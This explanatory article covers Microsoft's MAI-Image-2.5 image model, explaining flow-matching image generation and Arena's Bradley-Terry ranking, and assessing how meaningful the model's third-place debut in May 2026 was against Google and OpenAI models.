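# MAI-Image-2.5: Microsoft's text-to-image model of May 2026 and its third place on Arena

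## How image models make pictures and how voters rank them

MAI-Image-2.5 is a text-to-image model, a program that produces a picture from a written description (the prompt). Microsoft AI made it public on 26 May 2026 in the post *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026). Arena, formerly LMArena, is a public website where people vote between the outputs of two unnamed models. On 2 June Microsoft released the model to developers and added image editing, which changes an existing picture according to a written instruction.

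Understanding the model's design and its third place requires some background on how software turns a sentence into a picture and how votes become a ranking.

### From noise to a picture

Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026), which covers the model's design, uses, tests and limits, describes a training set of images paired with detailed captions. A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, for red, green and blue. During training, the network has to learn which arrangements of numbers go with which words.

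Microsoft calls the model "diffusion-based". A diffusion model makes an image by turning random noise into a picture over many small steps. During training, software adds noise to a photograph a little at a time until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse this process stage by stage. Zhang and Tang (2024), in *Text-to-Image Synthesis*, a survey of 490 papers, treat a 2020 system, the Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Model, as the milestone. In that system, the noisy picture at stage t is √α_t · image + √(1 − α_t) · noise, where α_t shrinks as the noise increases. To make a new picture, the software starts from fresh noise and runs the learned steps. Different starting noise gives a different picture, even for the same prompt.

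The model card also names a "flow-matching loss". Flow matching is a training method in which the model learns the direction that carries noise towards a real image. Like ordinary diffusion it goes gradually from noise to data, but, as *GlyphAtlas* (2026) summarises the difference, it does so along a straight path and in continuous time. The standard form is short:

x_t = (1 − t) · noise + t · image

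At t = 0 the mixture x_t is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the finished image. In between, it moves along a straight line at a constant rate, and that rate is image minus noise. For each training example the software picks a captioned image, draws some noise, picks a random t and computes the mixture. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and outputs a direction v. The loss is the squared error:

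loss = average of (v − (image − noise))²

(Some papers run the clock the other way, with the image at t = 0, which flips the signs. *Text-to-Image Rectified Flow as Plug-and-Play Priors* (2024) points out that even the papers that introduced the idea disagree on this.)

For example, a pixel's brightness, on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, might be 0.8 in the training image and −0.6 in the random noise. The correct direction is then 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.6) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.25. The network receives this value, along with those of all the other pixels, and should output 1.4 for this pixel. If it outputs 1.1, the squared error is 0.09, and training adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the error. If every output were correct, four steps of 0.25 in t would move the pixel from −0.6 through −0.25, 0.10 and 0.45 to 0.80.

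Small steps help because a new prompt has no single correct picture. Suppose half of the pictures that fit the prompt have snow at that spot (0.8) and half have a grey coat (0.0). At t = 0 the mixture is all noise and doesn't indicate which it will be, so the output with the smallest average error points to the mean of the two, 0.4. From the pixel's starting value of −0.6, the direction is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. One full-length step would put the pixel at 0.4, which is neither snow nor coat, and a whole picture made that way would be a blur. A quarter-length step moves the pixel only to −0.35. The network then runs again on the partly formed picture, and by now the random values in the original noise have begun to make one version more likely than the other. The direction changes, and each further step makes the picture a bit more definite.

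The path the software follows is therefore bent, even though every training line was straight. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the image model Stable Diffusion 3, explains that a curved path takes many steps to follow accurately, while a perfectly straight one would take a single step. Each step requires one run of the whole network, so straighter paths need less computation. Among the models tested in *GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024), SDXL took 50 steps and FLUX.1-dev took 20, while versions that their developers had trained to use fewer steps took four or even one.

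The prompt enters at every step. A separate network, the text encoder, first turns the words into numbers, and the image network uses these to work out its direction. Developers usually add guidance, a trick that strengthens the prompt's pull. The software computes one direction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

v = v_without + w · (v_with − v_without)

*SteerFlow* (2026) describes w as a scale that amplifies the prompt's signal when it is above 1. In the pixel example, v_with was 1.0. If the average over all training pictures, whatever their captions, is 0.1 at that pixel, then v_without is 0.7. With w = 3, the guided direction becomes 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.6, and the first quarter-step ends at −0.20 instead of −0.35. The guided direction also points to a final brightness of 1.0, whiter than the snow in any of the example's pictures, which suggests why setting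 w too high produces harsh, overdone images.

Many current systems work on compressed images instead of pixels. An autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and unpacks them again, turns each training image into a smaller grid of numbers, and the system adds noise and takes its steps on that grid. Esser and colleagues built Stable Diffusion 3 this way. The arithmetic above stays the same, with a compressed value in place of the pixel.

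Microsoft names the method behind MAI-Image-2.5, but the model card doesn't specify the path, number of steps or guidance scale, and it doesn't describe a text encoder or a compressed space. A straight line is a reasonable guess for the path, since *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026) reports that recent leading models have adopted it.

The missing detail matters because flow matching is a family of recipes that differ in quality. Esser and colleagues trained 61 formulations on two datasets and ranked them under 24 combinations of settings. Plain straight-line training got an average rank of 5.67 (lower is better), well behind an older noise-predicting recipe at 2.88. Straight-line training that concentrated on the middle values of t, where the direction is hardest to predict, ranked best at 1.54. Zhang and Tang therefore ask anyone comparing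 systems to report the training objective, network architecture and sampling procedure together, and not to credit a difference to "flow" alone. Outsiders know the training objective of MAI-Image-2.5 but little else about how it was made.

Training data can affect a model's ranking more than its architecture does. Jiang and colleagues found Playground V2.5 first and SDXL thirteenth in their 2024 ranking, although the two models share an architecture. The researchers point to Playground's private dataset as the difference.

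### From votes to scores

A prompt has no single correct picture, so the field relies on people to judge the results. Automatic measures exist, but Jiang and colleagues argue that these measures often miss what users care about. When the researchers asked AI models to predict human votes on generated images and videos, the best model in 2024, GPT-4o, averaged 49.19% accuracy.

On Arena, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models each answer it, the user picks the better answer, and the site then shows the models' names (Arena, *How It Works*). Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. Users can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes do not count. The design comes from a site for text models that opened in April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site used pairs because thousands of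 strangers will never share a grading standard, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. Voters who could not decide could choose "tie" or "both are bad".

Counting each model's wins would be unfair, since one model may have met weaker opponents than another. Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It assigns every image model a single number for strength and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two strengths. Fitting means finding the set of strengths under which the votes people cast are most probable. On the familiar Elo scale, which comes from chess, the formula is:

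P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the first model's score minus the second's. A gap that looks large on a leaderboard can be hard to notice from one picture to the next. A lead of 10 points gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.025)), or 51.4%, and a lead of 60 points gives 58.6%. At 130 points the stronger model should win 67.9% of the time, so voters would still prefer the weaker one in nearly a third of the pairings.

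The formula can also be used to calculate scores from votes. If model A beats model B in 64 votes out of 100, A's score is about 100 points higher. If B leads C by 100 points, A's predicted win rate against C is 76%, even if no one has compared the two. This makes it feasible to rank dozens of models, but it assumes that each model has a single strength, which isn't true of a model that excels at portraits and fails at posters. Chiang and colleagues note that the statistics of the fit hold up even when this assumption is false, so the error bars remain valid, but a single score still doesn't fully describe a model. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 500 to every score changes no prediction.

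The scale is still called Elo, but the ratings now come from a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all the votes at once. Chiang and colleagues switched from Elo to this method because it gives better estimates. In chess, Elo ratings change after every game, so the order of the games affects the result. Jiang and colleagues, who use the Bradley-Terry method on their own site, count a tie as half a win for each side.

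Some models collect far more votes than others because they have been around longer. Arena therefore gives battles between rarely paired models more weight when it calculates the scores. The company, then called LMArena, published the ranking code, so outsiders can rerun the calculation on the part of the voting data that it releases.

### What a rank can hide

Arena estimates each score from a limited number of votes and publishes a 95% confidence interval with it. If the estimation were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. The interval's width depends mostly on the number of votes. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, it is roughly ±22 points, and halving it takes four times as many votes.

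Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it goes on the leaderboard. Developers may test unreleased models under code names, including several variants at once. If one of these models becomes public, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

To separate two models that are 10 points apart, both intervals have to shrink to about ±5. In Arena's text-to-image table of mid-November 2026, the models with intervals of that size had between 24,000 and 84,000 votes each. The same table shows what happens short of that:

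| Place | Maker | Score | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Microsoft AI | 1330 ± 5 | 41,413 | 6 to 8 |
| 7 | Google | 1327 ± 9 | 4,961 | 6 to 8 |
| 8 | SpaceXAI | 1318 ± 7 | 9,919 | 6 to 8 |

The last column shows that the votes aren't enough to establish the order in the left-hand column. Even if the scores were exact, the 12-point gap between sixth and eighth place would give the sixth-place model a 51.7% chance of beating the eighth-place one.

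Arena calls that last column the rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above that model's lower limit. Two models count as tied if their spreads overlap, which can happen even when their intervals don't. In the November table, the second-place model scored 1406 ± 13 and the fifth-place model scored 1382 ± 4, so their intervals don't overlap, but their spreads (2 to 4 and 4 to 5) both include 4.

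The interval measures only the luck of the draw in the votes. Who votes, and what they ask for, is outside it.

### Categories and filters

People ask image models for very different things, and since 9 February 2026 Arena has published separate rankings for seven kinds of prompt:

- product, branding and commercial design
- 3D imaging and modelling
- cartoon, anime and fantasy
- photorealistic and cinematic imagery
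- art
- portraits
- text rendering, meaning legible, correctly spelled words inside an image

Arena drew up the categories after analysing more than 4 million prompts. About 43% of prompts fall under photorealistic and cinematic imagery and about 10% under 3D. A prompt can belong to several categories, so a request for a product label may well count as both branding and text rendering.

The overall ranking reflects this mix, so it favors a model that is good at photographs over one that is good at figurines. On the leaderboard of 28 January 2026, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 was thirteenth overall and sixth for portraits. Each category has fewer votes than the whole, so its intervals are wider. Microsoft gives ±8 points overall and ±22 in 3D for MAI-Image-2, the predecessor of MAI-Image-2.5. Even in a category with many votes, first place can remain uncertain. Arena (2026) put the two leading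 models in its art ranking of 29 November 4 points apart, based on 953,510 votes.

Arena also uses an AI filter to discard votes on about 15% of text-to-image prompts because they don't really ask for a picture. Some users want a résumé or a video, or try to edit an image without uploading one. When Arena recalculated the ranking without these prompts, strong models rose and weak ones fell, as one would expect if votes on such prompts are close to random. Suppose one model truly leads another by 130 points. If 15% of the votes between them are random, the stronger model's share of wins drops from 67.9% to 65.2%, and its calculated lead drops to 109 points. Scores from before and after a change of filter are therefore not strictly comparable, even for the same model.

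Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records changes to other filters, which deal with repetition and cheating. In July 2025 Arena tightened its limit on how many copies of the most common prompts may count, which removes around 10% of all votes. It also strengthened a filter for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, which catches less than 4%. Arena applied the limit on copies to the text-to-image ranking in January 2026. Since September 2025 it has also dropped the votes of users whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal.

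Spotting such users is hard. Chiang and colleagues tried a test that compares a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They ran it on 25 users they had identified by hand as abnormal and 25 normal ones. A strict setting caught 13 of the abnormal users and wrongly flagged one normal user. A looser setting caught 21 and wrongly flagged eight. Arena does not say in the changelog which test it uses now.

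Artificial Analysis, a separate testing company, runs another image leaderboard, the *Text to Image Leaderboard*. Voters see a prompt and two images and choose the image that better reflects the prompt. Its Elo scores use a different scale from Arena's, so the leader's 1339 points in June 2026 cannot be compared with an Arena score.

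## Microsoft's earlier image models and their rivals, October 2025 to April 2026

In early 2025, Microsoft used OpenAI's models to make nearly all the images in its Bing search engine and Copilot assistant, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s MAI-Image-2 enters the top three AI image generators in the world* (2026). By April 2026, it had released its own models, MAI-Image-1, MAI-Image-2 and a cheaper version called MAI-Image-2-Efficient.

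### Why Microsoft built its own models

Microsoft created its Microsoft AI division in March 2024. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the division to employees in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024). Suleyman would run it, and Karén Simonyan, who came with him from the startup Inflection, would be its chief scientist. The division took over Copilot, Bing and the Edge browser. Nadella still planned to build products on top of OpenAI's models.

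The partnership with OpenAI also restricted the new division's work. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that the deal barred Microsoft from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person at most mental tasks. It also capped the computing power Microsoft could use for any one model. Suleyman told them this cap was a serious handicap for so large a company.

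Microsoft released its first image model, which was a long way from AGI, while these restrictions still applied. It had already presented a speech model and a text model in August 2025. In *Two in-house models in support of our mission*, Microsoft AI explained in general terms that it needed "purpose-built models" to meet its goals. It said it would also keep using the best models from its partners and the open-source community.

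A new agreement with OpenAI changed the restrictions on 28 October 2025, two weeks after Microsoft announced MAI-Image-1. Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other companies, and it keeps rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (Microsoft, 2025). The agreement still caps the computing power Microsoft may use if it develops AGI with OpenAI's intellectual property, but the cap is well above what the leading models of the time had needed.

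The October agreement therefore can't be the reason Microsoft started on image models, though it may have helped the larger effort that followed. On 6 November Suleyman formed the MAI Superintelligence Team, the group behind MAI-Image-2. He told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft had been working towards "self-sufficiency" in AI for about a year and would need several more years to reach it. Windows Central's *OpenAI may have just handed Microsoft the keys to the AI kingdom* reports that this aim required Microsoft to train leading models "of all scales" with its own data.

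Microsoft also wanted in-house models to save money. On 17 March 2026, in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella and Suleyman both wrote to employees about "COGS" (cost of goods sold), which here means what Microsoft spends to run AI for its customers. Nadella expected in-house models to lower these costs, among other benefits. Suleyman said Microsoft needed the savings to serve AI at the scale it foresaw. Neither gave a figure, for images or anything else.

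VentureBeat applied the argument to images. If Microsoft can make them with its own model, it has less reason to license OpenAI's and pay OpenAI a share of the revenue. Within two weeks, part of that argument no longer applied, because the companies amended their agreement again on 27 April (the date given by Directions on Microsoft, 2026) and Microsoft announced that it would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share, though the cost of computing remained. The amendment also gave Microsoft a new reason to have its own models, because its licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive and OpenAI can now sell all its products through competing cloud companies.

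### MAI-Image-1

Suleyman announced MAI-Image-1 on 13 October 2025. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025), it was the first image model the company had developed entirely in-house. Microsoft AI said the team had tried to avoid repetitive pictures and a generic style by selecting training data carefully, testing the model on tasks close to real creative work and taking advice from people in creative professions. The company considered the model strongest at photorealism, especially reflected light and landscapes, and described it as faster than many larger models, but gave no figures for speed or size.

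TestingCatalog (2025) found MAI-Image-1 in ninth place on Arena on 12 October, with a preliminary score of 1096. The Chinese model Hunyuan-image-3.0 was first. TechBriefly (2025) reports 1154 points for Google's Nano Banana, in second place, and 1123 for OpenAI's model, in seventh. By the Elo formula, voters should have preferred Google's image to Microsoft's in 58% of pairings, and OpenAI's to Microsoft's in 54%. Neowin's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2 cracks the top 3, challenging Google and OpenAI* (2026) later described MAI-Image-1 as "significantly lagging behind other AI labs" at its debut. That is a fair description of its rank, but it overstates the difference a voter would have noticed.

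From 4 November, users of Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's website for making pictures, could choose between MAI-Image-1 and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o. Copilot used MAI-Image-1 automatically in one feature, the story mode of Audio Expressions, to illustrate spoken stories.

### MAI-Image-2

Microsoft AI released MAI-Image-2 on 19 March 2026 on MAI Playground, its public website for trying its models. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026), training ran from January to March 2026, so the release came less than three weeks after training ended.

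The card lists the model's size as 10 to 50 billion "non-embedding" parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and embeddings are the ones that represent words. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft launches new high-speed voice and image models* (2026) describes the non-embedding parameters as the parts that do the generating. The range is too wide to show what the model costs to run. At the common size of two bytes per parameter, a model at the bottom of the range would need 20 gigabytes of memory. A model at the top would need 100 gigabytes, more than the 80 on a standard Nvidia H100 chip.

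MAI-Image-2 accepts only text, up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so users can't give it a photograph to edit. Its images measure at most 1024 by 1024 pixels.

The team had asked photographers, designers and other visual artists what they needed. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2* lists the results: natural light and accurate skin tones, legible text for posters and diagrams, and detailed or surreal scenes. The model card compares the new model's scores with its predecessor's:

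| Category | MAI-Image-2 | MAI-Image-1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic and cinematic | 1201 ± 12 | 1104 ± 5 | 97 |
| Portraits | 1201 ± 17 | 1095 ± 6 | 106 |
| Product, branding and commercial design | 1191 ± 11 | 1085 ± 5 | 106 |
| Art | 1191 ± 18 | 1104 ± 7 | 87 |
| Cartoon, anime and fantasy | 1186 ± 14 | 1100 ± 5 | 86 |
| Text rendering | 1186 ± 12 | 1069 ± 5 | 117 |
| 3D imaging and modelling | 1184 ± 22 | 1096 ± 8 | 88 |
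| Overall | 1190 ± 8 | 1093 ± 4 | 97 |

These scores very probably come from Arena, though Microsoft AI's card attributes them only to "human raters". The seven categories are Arena's, and MAI-Image-1's score of 1093 is close to the 1096 it debuted with there. The gain of 97 points is large for five months, and means that voters should prefer the new model's picture to the old one's about 64% of the time.

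The claim that MAI-Image-2 is particularly good at photorealism has weaker support. Photorealistic imagery shares the top score with portraits, but all seven categories are within 17 points of each other, with intervals from ±11 to ±22. Scores from different categories also can't be compared directly, because each score only ranks a model against its competitors in that category. A model could score 1201 for photographs and 1186 for lettering and still be better at lettering, if its competitors were even stronger there. The gains are easier to interpret because they compare the same two models in every category. Text rendering gained the most, at 117 points, but the intervals are wide enough that its lead over portraits and product design could be due to chance.

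VentureBeat also cites a hands-on review by the news site Decrypt, whose reviewer praised the photorealism and found the lettering more consistent than expected. In some direct comparisons, the reviewer preferred MAI-Image-2 to OpenAI's higher-ranked model. The reviewer also complained that users had to wait 30 seconds between images, could make only 15 a day, and could make only square ones, and that the content filter blocked harmless creative prompts.

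Microsoft AI began introducing the model in Copilot and Bing Image Creator on the day of its release, and let a few business customers, such as the advertising group WPP, use it in their own software. Other developers got access on 2 April through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for AI models. Suleyman (2026), in *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry*, gave the price as $5 per million tokens of text input and $33 per million tokens of image output. He also reported, based on Microsoft's own traffic, that images in Foundry and Copilot now appeared at least twice as fast with similar quality, but he didn't say what he was comparing the model with. Microsoft was also gradually introducing the model in Bing and PowerPoint.

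### Third among families

Suleyman called MAI-Image-2 the "#3 family" on Arena in his announcement on X, which Neowin reproduces. Arena's main table ranks every model separately, so one developer can occupy several places, whereas a family ranking gives each developer one place for all its related models. Arena also ranks labs this way, and Vozpópuli reports that Microsoft AI was third, behind Google and OpenAI.

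The top of the main table in February 2026, as OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) recorded it, shows how much this can matter:

| Place | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT Image 1.5 HF | OpenAI | 1248 ± 5 |
| 2 | Gemini 3 Pro Image 2K | Google | 1237 ± 5 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro Image | Google | 1233 ± 5 |
| 4 | Grok Imagine | xAI | 1174 ± 6 |
| 5 | FLUX.2 Max | Black Forest Labs | 1169 ± 4 |

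MAI-Image-2's 1190 points would have placed it fourth in this table, or third counting by developer, because two of the three models above it are Google's. By the time Microsoft launched it, Google had released another model, Nano Banana 2, which was also ahead of it. That would put MAI-Image-2 fifth in the main table and still third by developer.

There is a good case for counting by family, because the two Google entries in the February table look like one model at two resolutions, and ranking Microsoft lower because a competitor entered the same model twice would be odd. For a customer who wants the best pictures and can only use one model at a time, though, the main table is more useful. MAI-Image-2, third by family, was also much closer to fourth than to second, at 16 points above xAI's best February score and 47 below Google's.

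Much of the coverage soon dropped the word "family". Neowin and The Next Web both reported that MAI-Image-2 was third on the leaderboard itself. Moneypenny (2026) kept the distinction in *Introducing MAI-Image-2-Efficient*, on a Microsoft blog, but Microsoft dropped it on a product page, writing only that the model "debuted #3". Without the distinction, the two launches are easy to confuse because MAI-Image-2.5 came third among single models in May.

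### The Efficient version

Microsoft AI released MAI-Image-2-Efficient on 14 April, less than four weeks after MAI-Image-2. It kept the price of text input at $5 per million tokens and cut the price of image output by 41%, from $33 to $19.50. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2-Efficient* (2026) also describes the new version as 22% faster and four times as efficient.

Speed here is how long one user waits for a picture, while efficiency is how many pictures a chip can produce in a given time. A chip can work on several pictures at once, so its output can rise far more than the waiting time falls. Microsoft AI measured the fourfold gain on Nvidia H100 chips at 1024 by 1024 pixels, processing however many pictures at once gave the best result, and it warns that results will differ under other conditions. If the gain held in everyday use, each picture would need a quarter of the chip time. The price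 fell by much less than three quarters, so Microsoft could keep a larger share of each sale (assuming that a picture still counts as the same number of tokens). Nadella and Suleyman had asked for this kind of saving in March.

Microsoft AI also claimed that the Efficient version was 40% faster on average than "other leading text-to-image models". The footnote names three Google configurations as the comparison. Microsoft AI accessed these through Google's developer service and its own models through Foundry, so the 40% figure includes any difference in speed between the two services. It also used the median time, and VentureBeat points out that a median doesn't show how long the slowest requests take, which can matter to a business that makes pictures in bulk.

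Quality is harder to assess. Microsoft attributes the savings to changes in the architecture and to pruning, which means removing parts of a network that contribute little. Pruning can reduce quality, but Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2e (Efficient) Model Card* (2026) has no separate scores for the efficient model and refers readers to those of the full model. Microsoft nevertheless promises "flagship quality" in the headline of its launch post.

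Microsoft's advice suggests that the two versions weren't equal. In the launch post, Microsoft AI recommends the Efficient version for product shots, advertising and short text such as headlines, and the full model for portraits, photorealistic scenes, illustration and longer text. In a post published the same day, Moneypenny also recommends the full model for detailed text, but recommends the Efficient version for illustration because of its sharp, defined lines.

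### Google and OpenAI

Google launched Nano Banana 2, officially Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, three weeks before MAI-Image-2. Raisinghani (2026), in *Nano Banana 2*, presents it as a faster model with many of the abilities of Google's flagship, Nano Banana Pro, and *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* puts its price at roughly half the flagship's. It could do several things that MAI-Image-2 could not. It could edit existing pictures, keep up to five characters and 14 objects looking the same across a series, and produce pictures in various shapes and at resolutions up to 4K, about four times the width of Microsoft's largest. It could also search the web for facts and reference images before drawing, which helps with a prompt about a particular building or a scientific diagram.

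Google could offer the new model to a very large audience immediately. On launch day, it began replacing Nano Banana Pro with the new model as the default image model in the Gemini app, and added it to Search and to its advertising and developer services.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Images 2.0, which uses the model GPT-Image-2, on 21 April, a week after MAI-Image-2-Efficient came out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That’s Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) reports that the company wanted to appeal to professionals with accurate charts, scientific diagrams and text in several languages. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026), it has a "Thinking" mode that can research a subject on the web, plan the layout and produce a consistent set of pictures.

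Arena announced the same day that GPT-Image-2 had entered its text-to-image ranking in first place with 1512 points. Nano Banana 2, in the version with web search, was second, 242 points behind, the largest gap Arena had ever seen. Since January, Google and OpenAI had been trading first place by small margins, with everyone else below about 1200. GPT-Image-2 would be expected to win 80% of pairings with Nano Banana 2, and 86% with MAI-Image-2 if that model still had its March score of 1190.

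GPT-Image-2 also took first place in both of Arena's editing rankings, which MAI-Image-2 couldn't enter because it accepted only text. GPT-Image-2's text-to-image score changed, but OpenAI still had a large lead when Microsoft's next model arrived five weeks later. Just before that, Google and OpenAI held all top five places, according to an Arena post that traeai reproduces.

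## The announcement of 26 May 2026 and what third place meant

The MAI Superintelligence Team announced MAI-Image-2.5 in a short post. Microsoft AI called the model its strongest so far and "a step change in quality" over MAI-Image-2, which it had released ten weeks earlier.

### What Microsoft promised

Microsoft AI claimed major improvements in text rendering, stylized illustration and commercial images such as packaging and product shots. It also said the model follows instructions closely and shows "strong visual reasoning" about objects, scene structure, lighting, scale and spatial relationships. If a prompt asks for a cup behind a vase beside a window, for example, the vase should hide part of the cup, the cup should be a plausible size, and light from the window should fall on both. The sample pictures include an ice cream tub and a bag of crisps with legible brand names, a close-up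 of fish scales, and three people sitting by a red car.

People could try the model on Arena the same day. Microsoft AI promised to bring it to MAI Playground and Microsoft Foundry within two weeks. The post doesn't mention Copilot, though MAI-Image-2 had begun to reach Copilot users on the day of its release.

The two-week promise probably comes from Arena's rules. Arena normally ranks only models that the public can use. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force that May, makes an exception for models that first appear publicly on Arena. The developer must publicly promise to release the model elsewhere within two weeks of the score and confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The score is preliminary until the official release. If the developer misses the deadline or releases a different model, Arena removes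 the tested model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

Arena listed the model as "mai-image-2.5-preview", and Microsoft met the deadline with a week to spare. It is harder to check whether the released model was identical to the one on Arena, as required. In the model card of 2 June, Microsoft gives the training dates as 17 April to "Ongoing" and promises an update when training is complete. Microsoft may have frozen one version for Arena and for release while it kept training another, but it doesn't explain this in the card.

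### Gains by category

The card also lists the scores behind the announcement. Like MAI-Image-2's scores, they very probably come from Arena, whose late-May table shows the same overall score of 1254.

| Category | MAI-Image-2.5 | MAI-Image-2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rendering | 1278 | 1186 ± 12 | 92 |
| Cartoon, anime and fantasy | 1268 | 1186 ± 14 | 82 |
| Product, branding and commercial design | 1263 | 1191 ± 11 | 72 |
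| 3D imaging and modelling | 1254 | 1184 ± 22 | 70 |
| Art | 1256 | 1191 ± 18 | 65 |
| Portraits | 1261 | 1201 ± 17 | 60 |
| Photorealistic and cinematic | 1247 | 1201 ± 12 | 46 |
| Overall | 1254 | 1190 ± 8 | 64 |

By the Elo formula, voters should prefer the new model's picture to the old one's 59.1% of the time overall, 62.9% on prompts that call for lettering, and 56.6% on photorealistic ones. That is a clear improvement for ten weeks' work, though voters would still prefer the old model's picture about four times in ten.

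The three areas Microsoft AI named in May had the largest gains. "Stylized illustration" corresponds to Arena's cartoon category, which includes manga, cel-shaded drawings, comic-book layouts and mythological subjects. "Commercial imagery" corresponds to its product and branding category, which covers logos, packaging, advertisements and app layouts. These two gains aren't independent of the gain in text rendering, because the categories overlap and better lettering can raise several scores at once.

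The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 pulls even with Google's Nano Banana 2 on benchmarks* describes a Microsoft chart of the three MAI models and lists portraits, text rendering and commercial images among the largest gains. But in the card, the gain in portraits is the second smallest.

The overall gain of 64 points is below the unweighted average of 70 across the seven categories, probably because the new model improved least on photorealistic prompts, the most common kind on Arena.

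Microsoft's card has no confidence intervals for MAI-Image-2.5, but they can be roughly estimated. Arena's late-May table gives the model ±8 points overall, the same as the card gives for MAI-Image-2. If users sent both models a similar mix of prompts, the category intervals should also be similar, at about ±12 for text rendering and for photorealism. The uncertainty in a difference is the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties, here √(12² + 12²), or 17. The gain in text rendering is then 92 ± 17 and the gain in photorealism 46 ± 17, so both are real, and text rendering very probably improved more. The 3D gain, at 70 ± 31, is much less precise. The order at the top of the table is also uncertain, since only 10 points separate text rendering from cartoons.

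Microsoft also slightly understated the overall gain. The card uses MAI-Image-2's Arena score from March, which had fallen to 1182 by late May. Comparing the two models' scores on the same day puts the new model 72 points ahead, so its expected share of wins against MAI-Image-2 is 60.2% rather than 59.1%.

The claims about lighting, scale and spatial relationships are harder to assess because none of Arena's categories isolates them. Arena's definition of the photorealistic category mentions lighting, and that of the 3D category mentions geometry, but voters choose between two whole pictures and give no reason. A voter might pick a picture with impossible shadows because the face is prettier. The scores don't isolate prompt following either. According to the card, raters considered both how well a picture matched the prompt and how appealing it looked, and one vote combines the two.

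Testing these abilities separately would require checking images against prompts with specific details, such as three cups to the left of a lamp. Neither the May post nor the card reports such a test. The small gain in photorealism doesn't refute the claim about lighting, since MAI-Image-2 was already built around natural light, but it doesn't particularly support the claim either.

### The ranking in late May

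The Chinese site DataLearner copied Arena's table at about the time of the announcement. The last column below applies Arena's rule for the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow:

| Place | Model | Maker | Score | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-Image-2 (medium) | OpenAI | 1388 ± 6 | 40,350 | 1 |
| 2 | Nano Banana 2, with web search | Google | 1271 ± 5 | 70,937 | 2 |
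| 3 | MAI-Image-2.5 preview | Microsoft AI | 1254 ± 8 | 5,264 | 3 to 4 |
| 4 | Nano Banana Pro | Google | 1245 ± 4 | 109,593 | 3 to 5 |
| 5 | GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 1241 ± 4 | 114,188 | 4 to 5 |
| 6 | Nano Banana Pro | Google | 1232 ± 5 | 82,642 | 5 to 7 |

(The copy labels the fifth row "GPT Image 1". That must be a mistake for GPT-Image-1.5, because another row with the same label has only 1115 points. The two Nano Banana Pro rows are probably the same two resolutions that Arena listed in February.)

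MAI-Image-2.5's interval runs from 1246 to 1262. The intervals of GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 lie wholly above it, so third is the best rank it could have. The fourth-place model's interval extends up to 1249 and overlaps it, so fourth is also possible. The lead over fourth place was 9 points, and the uncertainty in that difference is √(8² + 4²), also about 9. Third place was therefore the best estimate, but the lead was only just larger than luck in the votes could produce.

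For someone choosing a model, the sizes of the gaps matter more than the order. Nano Banana 2 should beat MAI-Image-2.5 in 52.4% of pairings, and MAI-Image-2.5 should beat GPT-Image-1.5 in 51.9%. Few users would notice either difference. GPT-Image-2 should beat MAI-Image-2.5 in 68.4% of pairings. Microsoft's model may be best described as one of a group of near-equals far behind OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

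The Decoder similarly described Microsoft's model as on par with Nano Banana 2 and clearly behind OpenAI's. That fairly describes what users would see, but strictly, Nano Banana 2 was ahead, since the two models' intervals don't overlap.

Microsoft's model card describes MAI-Image-2.5 as "on par with" GPT-Image-1.5 and the 2K version of Nano Banana Pro. *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*, a post Microsoft published the same day, says the model's scores "surpass" those of both models. The late-May text-to-image scores support both statements, but "on par" better describes leads of 13 and 9 points.

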